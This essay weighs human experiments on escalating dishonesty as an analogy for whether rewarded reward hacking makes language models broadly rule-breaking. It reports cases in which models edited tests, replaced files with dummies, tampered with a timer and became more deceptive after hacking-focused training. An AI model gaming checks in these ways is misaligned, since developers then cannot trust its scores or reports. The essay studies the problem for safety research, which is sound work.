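# Escalation of dishonesty in humans as an analogy for reinforced reward hacking

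## The question, reward hacking and how lying is measured

An employee adds a taxi ride he never took to an expense claim, and his company pays it. A language model (a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next) is asked to repair a faulty program. It instead edits the test so that the faulty code passes, and its training process rewards the result. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether small lies like the employee's lead to larger ones. In some experiments they did, and the brain's response to lying weakened as the lies grew. AI researchers and commentators have a similar intuition about models, that each rewarded cheat is practice in cheating and that enough practice produces a system that breaks rules elsewhere too. But the human experiments have had conflicting results, and a model in training differs from an employee in important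 ways, so the intuition needs checking for both people and models.

### What reward hacking is

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a training or test signal by a route its designers did not intend. A single act of this kind, such as editing the test, is an exploit. The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a gap between a goal, which is what developers want from the model, and a proxy, which is the literal way they measure it. An exploit does well on the proxy but badly on the goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several names for the same or closely related problems, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering.

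In an old example, an AI system playing a boat-racing video game learned to circle the checkpoints for points and never finished the course. Newer cases involve more steps. During one OpenAI training run, a model had to fix a code base and ran into an error with a data-handling library. It wrote a dummy version of the library, then replaced 19 other files with dummies until every test passed. In another case, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It copied the output of the reference solution, called this a "cheating route" in a code comment, and then tampered with the timer.

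Developers have not solved reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had run with the same test software. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

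### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Developers train a language model in two stages. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations continue (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Then, in post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its responses fit their preferences better.

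Reinforcement learning is one method for the second stage. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A grader scores each attempt, and in coding the grader is often a set of automatic tests. The training software then makes a gradient update, a small change to the parameters that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, with a formula setting how much more likely. This cycle repeats with new tasks a very large number of times over a long training run.

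If a model can pass a test either by repairing the code or by editing the test, both earn the same score and the update favours both, even if editing the test is forbidden. The same parameters also produce the model's medical advice and its answers about its own aims, so a change made because of one output can also change others, and developers cannot tell which ones just by inspecting the parameters.

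*RL creates split personas*, a post on this problem, distinguishes between a general lesson from a rewarded hack, that hacking is acceptable, and a conditional one, that hacking is acceptable in situations like this one. The post argues that training on other tasks weakens or cancels the general lesson, while parts of the conditional one survive. If that is right, rewarded exploits have a lasting effect, but mainly in situations similar to those where they were rewarded.

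### The practice claim

The practice claim is that each rewarded exploit strengthens a general disposition to break rules, as well as the exploit itself. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones the model did not meet in training. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Graders are imperfect, so training sometimes rewards an exploit.
2. The gradient update that follows makes that exploit more likely on similar tasks.
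3. The same update strengthens a broader tendency to break rules where doing so pays.
4. These broader effects add up over many rewarded exploits.
5. The tendency outlasts the reward that produced it, and it appears in kinds of act that training never rewarded.

Therefore each rewarded exploit leaves the model with a worse disposition than it had before.

Few people would dispute that imperfect graders reward some exploits, or that reinforcement learning makes rewarded exploits more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current models mainly to poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check. A reader can accept that explanation and still reject the practice claim, because a model rewarded for looking successful on such tasks may keep trying to look successful on similar ones without any broader tendency to break rules.

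The argument needs support for the broader tendency, and there is some evidence for it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on reward hacking in coding and then tested them for deception. Deception rose substantially on all three tests in GPT-4o, and on all but the test for made-up facts in o3-mini. Deceiving someone is a different act from gaming a test, so the training affected more than the behavior it rewarded. In o3-mini, deception about the use of tools also rose as training went on, while it fell in a comparison model without the hacking. This is what one would expect if the effects of individual exploits added up, but a rising average doesn't show how much any single exploit contributed.

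People have compared reward hacking to human behavior to make several different arguments. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) opened with teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish many weak papers because their careers depend on it. It also compared a model that alters its own reward to a person who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to his salary. Those comparisons are about bad incentives and the seriousness of the act, not about what cheating does to the person who cheats.

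Writers described reward hacking more in terms of character after November 2025, when Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research published a study in which a model that had learned coding exploits also showed sabotage and deception elsewhere. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* described the training as "spreading dishonest habits beyond coding to other tasks". In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi applied the practice claim to both people and machines, writing that learning to do such things anywhere "teaches an AI (or a human) to do misaligned-coded things everywhere". By "misaligned-coded" he means acts that the learner itself considers unwanted.

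Anthropic's *The persona selection model* asks "What sort of person cheats on coding tasks?" and answers that it is perhaps someone subversive or malicious. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding an exploit therefore gives the model evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the model also picks up that character's other bad traits. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

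That comparison fits the practice claim less well than it seems to. The child on stage may rehearse the bullying far more often than the child in the playground. The two cases differ in what the acts imply about the child, so on this view a few revealing acts might do more damage than many permitted ones. Marks and colleagues also apply the human analogy only to the Assistant, which they treat much like a character in a story, and they call the training of language models quite unlike human learning. They are unsure how complete their account is.

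### Five meanings of escalation and four of practice

In the strict sense, escalation means that dishonest acts become more frequent or larger with repetition. Writers who argue from human lying to AI training often need to show more than that, and "escalation" can refer to five different findings.

| Finding | The employee | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent acts | He pads every second claim, where he used to pad one in ten | It edits tests on a growing share of its tasks |
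| Larger acts | The false taxi ride becomes a false hotel bill | It moves from changing one test to replacing the whole test program |
| A stronger effect of gradual than of abrupt temptation | He takes more if the possible gain rises month by month than if it is large from the start | It commits a serious exploit more readily after training on minor ones than when it meets the serious one directly |
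| Carry-over | He still pads claims when there is little or nothing to gain | It still edits tests after the reward for doing so has gone |
| Generalization | He starts lying to customers | It starts deceiving users or disabling monitoring |

The practice claim depends most on carry-over and generalization. More frequent exploits are expected when the grader rewards them, and larger ones may mean only that the model has found exploits that score better. If the behavior did not carry over, developers could end the problem by repairing the grader. A model that edits tests but does not generalize from this would be a nuisance and a quality problem, but it would fall well short of having a general disposition to break rules. Experiments in which people's lies grow while lying is still rewarded, such as the well-known one with a jar of pennies, are therefore only indirect evidence about the practice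 claim.

Some carry-over is automatic in a model, because its parameters stay where training left them until somebody changes them, whereas a person can respond to a new incentive at once. The more informative test is to continue training with a repaired grader and see how quickly the exploits disappear.

"Practice" is ambiguous too. The employee may gain skill, such as by learning which receipts the accounts department never checks. He may form a habit and add the taxi ride each month without thinking about it. He may lose an inhibition. The unease that came with his first false claim may fade, which would be habituation, a weaker response to the same stimulus or act after repetition. Or he may find excuses that stop him from blaming himself, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. Finally, he may come to see himself as a cheat, so that another false claim no longer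 threatens his opinion of himself.

Skill, habit and loss of inhibition each have a possible counterpart in a model, and each would affect its behavior differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* holds that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can produce a "transferable meta-strategy", in which the model learns to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. This is closest to skill. It could make exploits more common wherever there is a grader to game, yet leave the model honest where there is none. A habit would be narrower, with the exploit appearing whenever a task resembles those in training. Losing an inhibition would mean that updates had undone earlier training against deception or rule-breaking, which could affect any behavior that training had covered.

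The blogger Nottingham connects the fourth sense with ordinary self-discipline advice to work in the library because it gives your future self evidence that you are the kind of person who works there. On that reading, the exploit matters because of what it implies about the model. This can work without a private self-image, as long as the model's pre-training text associates people who cheat with other bad behaviour.

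Inoculation prompting helps distinguish the four senses. It involves telling a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that learning it spreads less to other misconduct. A permitted exploit provides as much training and repetition as a forbidden one, so if permission stops the spread, skill and habit cannot explain the spread on their own. Marks and colleagues report that models trained to write insecure code on request did not become broadly misaligned, whereas models trained to write it unasked did. This favours the explanation from character, though a lost inhibition remains possible, since a permitted act does not require overcoming an inhibition.

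### How laboratories measure lying

METR could mark individual attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating. Researchers who study people often design their experiments so that they can't identify individual lies, because participants lie less when the experimenter can observe the truth. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty, many of which detect lying in a group without identifying individual liars.

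In a die-roll task, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays them that many dollars. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5 in the long run. Suppose that 1,000 people report an average of 4.2. The experimenter has paid out 4,200 dollars instead of the 3,500 or so that honest reports would have cost, so roughly 700 dollars went to lies. But the experimenter can't tell whether any particular person who reported a six lied, because about one in six honest people rolls a six. The estimate also needs a large group, because ten honest people would average 4.2 or more about one time in nine by luck alone, while a thousand would practically never do so.

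Different kinds of lying can also produce the same average. The average would be 4.2 if 28% of the group claimed a six whatever they rolled and everyone else told the truth, or if about 84% of those who rolled less than six added a single point. The full set of reports can distinguish these cases, because the first would produce 40% sixes and the second would leave hardly any ones. This matters for research on escalation, because a rising average over repeated rounds may come from more people lying or from the same people telling bigger lies.

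Other tasks have different limitations. In a coin-flip task, only heads pays, so reports of 75% heads against an expected 50% reveal lying. But every lie is the same size, so escalation can appear only as more frequent lying. In a matrix task, people search grids for two numbers that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved. Some versions compare their reports with those of a group whose answers the experimenter checks, and others use a hidden code to match each report to the person's actual work. A false report in this task can be an honest miscount. In a sender–receiver game, one player advises another about which option pays better, and the experimenter sees every false message.

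Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar percentage of people lie in die-roll and matrix tasks, but that liars in die-roll tasks lie to a considerably greater degree, so the choice of task affects how much lies can grow. They also note that most people who cheat do so only as far as they can still appear honest, to themselves or to others, which is some evidence for the idea of a self-image in humans. They found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results over null ones, in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour, so experiments in which lies did not grow may have gone unpublished.

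## Growing lies and a fading brain response in the penny-jar experiment

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, used photographs of jars full of pennies to estimate the size of each lie each person told, which isn't possible with a die-roll task. The lies grew over the course of the task when the liar stood to gain, and the response of a brain region linked to emotion faded as the lying continued.

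### The adviser and the estimator

The researchers recruited 58 people, with an average age of about 23, from University College London's volunteer pool. Each met a confederate of the experimenters who posed as another participant. The participant acted as adviser and the confederate as estimator. On each trial, the adviser saw a large photograph of a jar of one-penny coins for three seconds, then had up to four seconds to enter advice on how much money it held, to the nearest pound. The adviser believed that the estimator saw a smaller picture of the same jar for one second, received the advice through a linked computer and submitted an estimate for both of them.

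At first the experimenters told both players that they would earn more if the estimate was accurate. They then privately told the adviser that every jar held between £15 and £35, and that in some parts of the experiment pay would no longer depend only on accuracy. The estimator supposedly knew neither fact. The adviser could now gain by misleading a partner who had no reason to distrust the advice.

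Each adviser completed four blocks of 60 trials, in an order that varied from person to person. Every block showed the same 30 jars twice, and only the pay rule changed between blocks.

| Block | What paid the adviser | What paid the estimator | Average exaggeration | Growth over the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An accurate estimate | An accurate estimate | Zero by definition | Not applicable |
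| Selfish | A high estimate | An accurate estimate | £7.11 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Shared gain | A high estimate | A high estimate | £12.84 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Costly | An accurate estimate | A high estimate | −£0.16 | No (p = 0.79) |

The baseline block lets the researchers measure lies without asking anyone to admit to lying or instructing anyone to lie. Suppose an adviser says £24 and £26 for the two showings of a jar in the baseline block, an average of £25. If the same adviser says £33 for that jar in the selfish block, the lie counts as £8. Someone who tends to underestimate the money in a jar will do so in both blocks, so the subtraction removes most honest misjudgement. Some remains because a person's estimate of the same jar varies from one look to the next.

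Garrett and colleagues also tried to keep rewards from making the lies grow. They told participants that the amount available would vary at random from trial to trial, but never disclosed it. Participants got no feedback after any trial, and they expected their pay to depend on a single trial drawn at random at the end, so they couldn't watch their winnings build up. In reality there was no estimator, and everyone received the same fixed sum. An adviser who exaggerated by £12 after exaggerating by £8 therefore couldn't see whether the bigger lie had earned more, whereas a model in training gets a score for every attempt.

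### How the lies grew

The researchers excluded three people, one of them for suspecting that the estimator was a confederate, which left 55. They fitted a line to the size of each person's lies over the 60 trials, then tested whether the average slope was above zero, controlling for how much each person lied at the start and whether they were in the brain scanner. The average slope was positive in the selfish and shared-gain blocks. In the costly block, where exaggerating would have reduced the adviser's own pay, people barely lied and their advice didn't rise over the trials.

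The system accepted advice of up to £99, but even on the last trial the average lie was far below the maximum. People lied more when their partner gained too, so concern for the partner affected how much they lied, but it didn't stop the selfish lies from growing.

The study's correlations look more dramatic than these slopes, but they describe the group average and don't show how closely a typical person's lies followed the trial number. Garrett and colleagues averaged the lies of all 55 people on each of the 60 trials, then correlated these averages with the trial number. The correlation was 0.66 for the selfish block and 0.83 for the shared-gain block, where 1 would mean that the averages lay exactly on a rising line.

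Averaging over 55 people cancels most of the ups and downs in each person's answers and leaves the drift they share. If each person's lies correlated with the trial number at only 0.12, and their other ups and downs were unrelated to other people's, the group averages would correlate with the trial number at about 0.67. Individual correlations of 0.20 would be enough to produce 0.83, even though the trial number would then account for only 4% of the variation in the size of each person's lies. Many participants could therefore have told steady or even shrinking lies while the group average rose quite smoothly. The correlations also don't measure how steep the rise was. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the same journal, describe it as small but gradual.

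A follow-up experiment separated the adviser's interest from the partner's. Lying raised only the adviser's pay in one condition and only the partner's pay in the other. Each condition ran twice, once with pay for overestimates and once with pay for underestimates, so that a general habit of entering bigger numbers would not be mistaken for growing dishonesty.

Among the 25 people in the final sample, lies that paid the adviser grew in both directions (p = 0.01 for each). Lies that paid only the partner showed no significant growth in either direction. The difference between the two conditions was also significant (p = 0.01), which had to be tested directly because a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. People did lie for the partner, but those lies were above zero from the start and stayed roughly level, whereas their lies for themselves began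 close to zero and rose.

The follow-up also revealed a weakness in the first experiment. The researchers began with 35 people and asked whether they had any reservations about the estimator. Only three said yes. But when the researchers revealed that the estimator was a confederate and asked whether participants had suspected it, ten said yes and were excluded. Some of the ten may have claimed more suspicion than they had felt. Even so, the first experiment relied on the question about reservations and excluded only one person for suspicion. Several of its 55 participants therefore probably doubted that they were deceiving anyone, which would have made them feel less guilty about lying.

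It is also unclear whether people planned to tell bigger lies or did so without planning to. In the first experiment, nobody who described their strategy said they had tried to raise their overestimates gradually. In the follow-up, 12% said so for the lies that paid them, and 44% ticked a gradual increase on a list where they could choose any number of strategies. Some of the growth may therefore have come from people deliberately testing how far they would go. But 28% ticked the same box for lies that paid only the partner, which didn't measurably grow, so these answers are a poor guide to what people did.

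Boredom and tiredness are less plausible explanations, since they should have affected lies for the partner too. The growth is therefore reasonable evidence that selfish lies can get larger with repetition even when the liar gets no feedback. However, later experiments have not always found a rising trend. In Reis, Pfister and Foerster's *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), die-roll reports drifted slightly downwards.

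### What the scans measured

Twenty-five of the 55 people in the first experiment did the task in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby nerve cell activity by some seconds. The researchers chose where in the brain to look using Neurosynth, a tool that combines the results of thousands of imaging studies. They searched for places where activity makes it more likely that a study uses the word "emotion". The resulting region was mostly the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain.

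The researchers next tested whether the brain's response to lying faded. Because the lies grew over the block, and a bigger lie might cause a bigger response, they needed to compare lies of the same size told early and late. They multiplied the size of each lie by the number of trials left and divided the result by 100. A £5 lie counted as 3 on the first trial, 1.5 halfway through and 0.05 on the last. This weighted value is the time-weighted regressor. A regressor is a variable that a statistical model uses to explain a measurement. The model also included the size of the lie and the number of trials left as separate variables. If the weighted value still helped to explain the brain signal, a lie of a given size had produced a stronger response early in the block than late.

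The signal declined in the selfish block (p = 0.027) but not in the costly block, and the two blocks differed significantly (p = 0.007). The number of trials left had no detectable effect of its own, so the decline wasn't simply due to people losing interest. The results were similar when the researchers analyzed only the part of the region inside the amygdala.

This is evidence of habituation, but it doesn't show a strong response to the first lie. When the researchers ignored timing and averaged over all trials, they found no positive response anywhere in the region in either block. The result is about how the signal related to timing and the size of the lie. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* nonetheless described activity in the region as high when people first lied and lower afterwards.

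The costly block is also a weak comparison. Advisers hardly lied in it, so the analysis mostly counted normal variation in their guesses as dishonesty. The follow-up condition in which people lied steadily for a partner would have been a better comparison, but the follow-up did not include scans. The study therefore doesn't show whether the amygdala's response also fades when people lie repeatedly for somebody else.

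### Whether the fading response predicted the next lie

Garrett and colleagues also asked whether a drop in the brain's response came before a bigger lie. They divided the signal on each trial by the size of the lie to get the signal per pound of dishonesty, then calculated how far this figure had dropped since the previous trial. They tested whether a larger drop went with a larger increase in lying on the next trial.

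Suppose the signal is 2 units when an adviser lies by £4, and still 2 units when the adviser lies by £5 on the next trial. The signal per pound falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a drop of 0.1. If the next lie is £7, the increase is £2. The analysis fitted a line through many such pairs of drops and increases for each person, then averaged the slopes. The average slope was significantly above zero in the selfish block (p = 0.021), meaning that if there were no real relation, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up in about 2% of such experiments. The average slope in the costly block was not significantly different from zero.

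This calculation has a problem because the size of the current lie appears on both sides. The brain signal is divided by it, and the increase to the next lie is measured from it. A random jump in the current lie therefore changes both quantities, so they can be related even if the brain signal carries no information about lying.

To see how, imagine a brain signal that never changes and lies that vary at random around £5. An adviser lies by £5, then by £10, then by £5 again. If the signal is always 2, the signal per pound falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the next lie is £5 smaller. A drop in signal per pound is then followed by a decrease in lying, the opposite of the published result. But fMRI signals are measured against a reference level and can be negative. If the signal is always −2, the signal per pound rises from −0.4 to −0.2, and the next lie is again £5 smaller. Now a rise is followed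 by a decrease in lying, so a drop would be followed by an increase, as Garrett and colleagues reported. Arithmetic alone could therefore have hidden a real effect or created a false one, depending on whether the typical signal was above or below zero. Very small lies add to the problem because dividing by a number close to zero produces extreme values. The researchers left out trials with a lie of exactly zero, but that still leaves lies of a pound or less.

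As a check, the researchers ran a permutation test, repeating the analysis 1,000 times and each time pairing one participant's brain data with another's behaviour. More than 95% of these runs failed to reproduce the pattern. In *Why being dishonest is a slippery slope*, an article for general readers, Sharot and Garrett (2016) take this to mean that a person's brain response predicts only that person's later lies. The test is evidence against one alternative explanation, that any fading signal would appear to predict any rising series of lies.

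Whether the shuffling test also controls for the shared term depends on the order of the steps. If the researchers divided one person's signal by that same person's lies before using the result to predict somebody else's lies, the shuffling removed the shared term. An effect created by arithmetic would then have appeared in the real data but not in the shuffled data, and the test would have missed it. If they instead divided one person's signal by the other person's lies, the shared term stayed in the shuffled data, and the absence of the pattern there is good evidence that arithmetic didn't cause it. The published description of the method fits either order. A more direct check would be to enter the raw signal and the size of the lie as separate predictors of the next lie.

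The evidence that the response faded is stronger than the evidence that the fading predicted larger lies, because the time-weighted analysis controlled separately for the size of the lie. Both findings come from 25 people and have modest p-values. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the results needed replication in a larger sample. Replication is especially important in this field because researchers have since questioned the data behind some other well-known studies of dishonesty.

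### From the amygdala to guilt

Tali Sharot, the study's senior author, explained the result to Scientific American using the example of cheating on taxes. The first time you cheat, you feel bad, and this limits how much you cheat. By the next time you have adapted, so less holds you back. Sharot and Garrett compare this to someone who stops noticing the smell of their perfume and puts on more and more of it.

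This may well be right, but the experiment measured blood oxygen, not guilt. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a particular mental state from activity in a brain region. The inference is reliable only if the region is active mainly in that state. If a region responds to guilt but also to surprise, money and loud noises, activity there is weak evidence of guilt, and a decline in activity is weak evidence that guilt has faded.

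Neurosynth reduces the problem somewhat. Many imaging studies show that emotion activates the amygdala, but reverse inference needs the probability that emotion is involved given that the amygdala is active. Neurosynth estimates something close to this, but its estimate is based on whether the word "emotion" appears in a study's text, and emotion covers much more than guilt. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* (Weston, 2018) reviews findings that link the amygdala to economic value, importance, social status and trustworthiness, as well as to unpleasant things. In one experiment, monkeys saw some images paired with a liquid reward and others paired with an unpleasant puff of air. Cells in the amygdala signalled which outcome an image predicted, and their response changed soon after the researchers swapped the pairings. So a weaker response to lying could mean that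 people felt less guilt, felt less excitement, or no longer saw the decision as important.

Garrett and colleagues are more careful about the emotional interpretation in their paper than in their public remarks. They present it as speculation and urge caution about reverse inference. They also leave open whether the emotion itself had faded or the lies had come to stand out less.

To test whether the fading signal might be excitement, the researchers looked at the nucleus accumbens, the region most strongly associated with pleasant things. They found no sign of habituation there, and they argue that fading pleasure is therefore a less likely explanation. This helps a little, but a study of 25 people could easily miss a real effect, and the amygdala also responds to pleasant things. They also found no habituation in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control. The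 anterior insula, which other studies have connected with dishonesty and unpleasant feelings, did show some habituation, though less consistently than the amygdala. That slightly favours the guilt interpretation. It also means that Sharot and Garrett overstated the result when they told general readers that the decline appeared only in the brain's emotion network, unless they counted the insula as part of it.

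Engelmann and Fehr accept that the results are consistent with a blunted emotional response, but write that the link between emotion and growing dishonesty "needs to be tightened by future research". They propose recording bodily arousal (changes in sweating and heart rate that accompany strong feelings) while people's lies grow. If guilt is fading, arousal should fall too. They also want researchers to ask participants how they feel and whether they notice their standards slipping. They add that the brain doesn't seem to have separate systems for emotion and thinking, so the amygdala's signal needs to be studied together with the prefrontal areas that help evaluate honesty.

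They also suggest that extreme dishonesty may instead result from habit. The amygdala is central to forming habits, and people whose amygdala reacts weakly might more easily form a habit of lying. The scans therefore fit lost inhibition best among the different senses of practice, but they don't rule out habit.

### Drugs, placebos and bodily arousal

Brain scans can show that a signal falls before a lie grows, but only an experiment that changes emotion can show that less emotion causes more cheating. Garrett and colleagues cite one that Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané published in 1964. Dienstbier (1984), in *The role of emotion in moral socialization*, attributes the experiment to Schachter and a colleague named Ono, and reports that college students who had taken chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, cheated more. According to Macmillan Learning's *The Two-Factor Theory of Emotion*, a teaching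 text, the students marked their own psychology exams in complete privacy.

Garrett and colleagues write that students who took chlorpromazine and responded to it were twice as likely to cheat as students given a placebo. The usual summary applies this figure to everyone who took the drug. Random assignment makes the drug and placebo groups comparable at the start, but picking out the responders afterwards can undo this, because people who react strongly to a tranquilliser may differ in other ways from people who don't. Sharot and Garrett's popular article doesn't mention that the figure covers only responders, and it calls the pills beta-blockers, which are a different class of drug. The difference matters because chlorpromazine also sedates people and acts directly on the brain, so students who cheated more may have felt less guilt, or they may have been drowsy and less concerned about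 getting caught.

Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) criticized a related drug study by Schachter from this period, in which people watched a comic film after an injection of adrenaline, chlorpromazine or a placebo. It concluded that the evidence did not support the theory of emotion that Schachter and his co-author drew from it, since the effects of adrenaline and placebo did not differ significantly. The effect of chlorpromazine was the stronger part of that study, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to the cheating experiment. It is still a reason not to rely heavily on a single result from 1964.

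In his own experiments, Dienstbier tested the role of emotion without changing anyone's body chemistry. He and a colleague gave 105 first-year students a placebo. They told some students that it might cause a racing heart, trembling hands, a flushed face and butterflies in the stomach, and told the rest to expect side effects unrelated to arousal. The students then failed a deliberately difficult vocabulary test and had seven minutes alone with the correct answers. Among those who expected signs of arousal, 49% changed at least one answer, compared with 27% of the others. The researchers proposed that students tempted to cheat felt nervous, and that those who could blame the pill no longer took the feeling as a warning.

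At first the effect appeared almost entirely in men, but in a later experiment it also appeared in women when the social threat of failing the test was weaker. In another follow-up, students who only paid attention to such symptoms, without a pill to blame for them, did not cheat more. If Dienstbier's account is correct, whether people hold back depends on how they interpret their arousal as well as how strong it is. A person might cheat more after repeated lies because the unease has faded, or because he has found another explanation for it. The second possibility is closer to moral disengagement than to habituation, and a scan of the amygdala might not distinguish the two.

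These experiments support the idea that weaker or reinterpreted arousal leads to more cheating. But they studied a single opportunity to cheat, so they don't show whether repeated lying weakens arousal, which the penny-jar account also requires. Later studies support parts of this account. In Waid, Orne and colleagues' *Meprobamate Reduces Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception* (1981), men tried to deceive an experimenter who was recording their bodily responses. Changes in the skin's electrical response revealed the deception of men who had taken a placebo or nothing, but not of those who had taken a tranquilliser. Lying therefore seems to produce arousal that a drug can suppress, but the men were lying as part of the experiment, so the study doesn't show whether they would have chosen to lie more.

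Pittarello, Conte and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional intelligence buffers the effect of physiological arousal on dishonesty*, recorded skin conductance and heart rate during a card game in which players could avoid losing money by not reporting a certain card. Higher skin conductance was associated with less cheating. This is what one would expect if arousal restrains people, but the correlation could also arise because some players were both more easily aroused and more honest for another reason. Engelmann and Fehr asked for different evidence, a record of arousal falling as the same people's lies grow.

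The closest thing to such a record comes from research on risk. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes three virtual-reality experiments, with 160, 35 and 30 people, in which participants repeatedly walked on a plank that appeared to hang in mid-air. Over time, they reported weaker emotions and took more risk. People whose anxiety or excitement fell faster tended to increase their risk-taking more, but initial emotions and general anxiety did not predict how quickly risk-taking increased. Unlike the penny-jar study, these experiments measured feelings over repeated acts, and their results fit the idea of emotional habituation well.

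The virtual-plank results also complicate the guilt explanation. Walking along a virtual plank isn't wrong, so it gives people nothing to feel guilty about, and their excitement faded along with their anxiety. *Feeling Less, Risking More*, a preprint of the same research, suggests that lower anxiety left people freer to take risks, while lower excitement may have driven them to take more. Lies could grow for the same two reasons. An adviser who finds cheating a little thrilling might need a bigger lie to get the same thrill, even if their guilt hasn't changed.

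### Lies told for someone else

Garrett and colleagues suspect that a similar loss of response could explain growth in risk-taking or violence, and the plank experiments provide some support for this in the case of risk-taking. But the same process occurring separately in different activities would not imply that practice at lying makes a person more violent or reckless. The penny-jar experiment could not test for such generalization because it involved only one kind of dishonest act.

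The follow-up is a better test of what repetition can do by itself. People who lied for a partner entered false advice over as many trials as when they lied for themselves. If lies grew simply because people repeated them, through greater skill or a stronger habit, lies for the partner should have grown too. Garrett and colleagues suggest that people may regard a lie told purely for another person's benefit as morally acceptable. Such a lie would cause little unease from the start, so repetition would have little unease to reduce.

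The follow-up had only 25 participants, too few to rule out slow growth in the lies told for a partner. The estimated trend was slightly upward but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The follow-up does show that selfish lies grew faster. Garrett and colleagues concluded that repeating a dishonest act is not enough to make it escalate, and that the liar must also have something to gain.

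## Cheating when the pay for it rises slowly or suddenly

In the penny-jar experiment, the pay rule stayed the same throughout each block and the lies grew anyway. Outside the laboratory, the temptation often grows too. Bernard Madoff, who stole $18 billion from investors, told Vanity Fair that you start by taking a few hundred or a few thousand, get comfortable with that, and before long it snowballs. But the money within his reach presumably grew along with his thefts, so his account doesn't show whether the early thefts made the later ones easier or whether he would have stolen as much on his first day, given the chance.

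Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, separated these possibilities by raising the pay for cheating to the same level in steps for some people and all at once for others. At that level, the people whose pay had risen in steps cheated more.

### Three rounds of problems for cash

In one of the four studies, 73 college students did three rounds of the matrix task, which uses number grids. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, students got an answer sheet after each round, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. A hidden code let the researchers identify false claims afterwards.

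The groups differed only in how much students were paid for each correct answer. The last column shows how much a student would gain in total by claiming one extra answer in every round.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain from one false answer per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Consistent | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

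By round 3, a false answer paid every student $2.50, yet students in the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the other groups.

The abrupt group had a sudden jump in pay, but unlike the gradual group, it also had no earlier chance to cheat for money. Students may need a round or two to notice that nobody seems to be checking. The consistent group makes this explanation less likely, because it had as many paid rounds as the gradual group and twice as much to gain overall, but cheated less. Resentment at low pay doesn't explain the result either, since the abrupt group worked two rounds without pay and had the most to resent.

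Welsh and his co-authors argue that people find small offences easier to justify than large ones. A student who claims an unsolved grid for 25 cents can dismiss it as minor, and doing the same for $1.00 then seems only a little worse. A student who is offered $2.50 from the start has no smaller offence to begin with. However, the offence is always the same false claim to have solved a grid. Only the pay rises, and few people would call lying for $2.50 a major fraud.

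The 73 students were in three groups of only about 24 each. If twelve students had cheated in one group and six in another, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The case for the effect therefore depends on the other studies agreeing. *The slippery slope is all downhill*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the team used three different tasks across the four studies.

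Two of the studies, with 92 and 207 people, used a dots task. Participants briefly see a pattern of dots and say which side of a line has more of them, but one answer pays more whether or not it is correct. When the lower-paying side has more dots, participants earn less by answering truthfully. In the study with 92 people, such opportunities to cheat became gradually more common over 50 rounds for one group and appeared only in the last five rounds for the other. Both groups again ended with the same incentives, and the gradual group cheated more. Reeck and Ariely (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* and found that 12 people in the gradual group (26.1%) and 3 in the abrupt group (6.5%) ended the task by cheating at every chance.

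### The route to the temptation

Suppose two employees each get the chance to submit a false invoice for $1,000, but only the first has previously had chances to do the same for $10 and $100. If the first is more likely to submit the invoice, the size of the temptation can't be the reason. Welsh and colleagues made this comparison, which is a better test of a slippery slope than watching somebody's thefts grow while the opportunities grow too.

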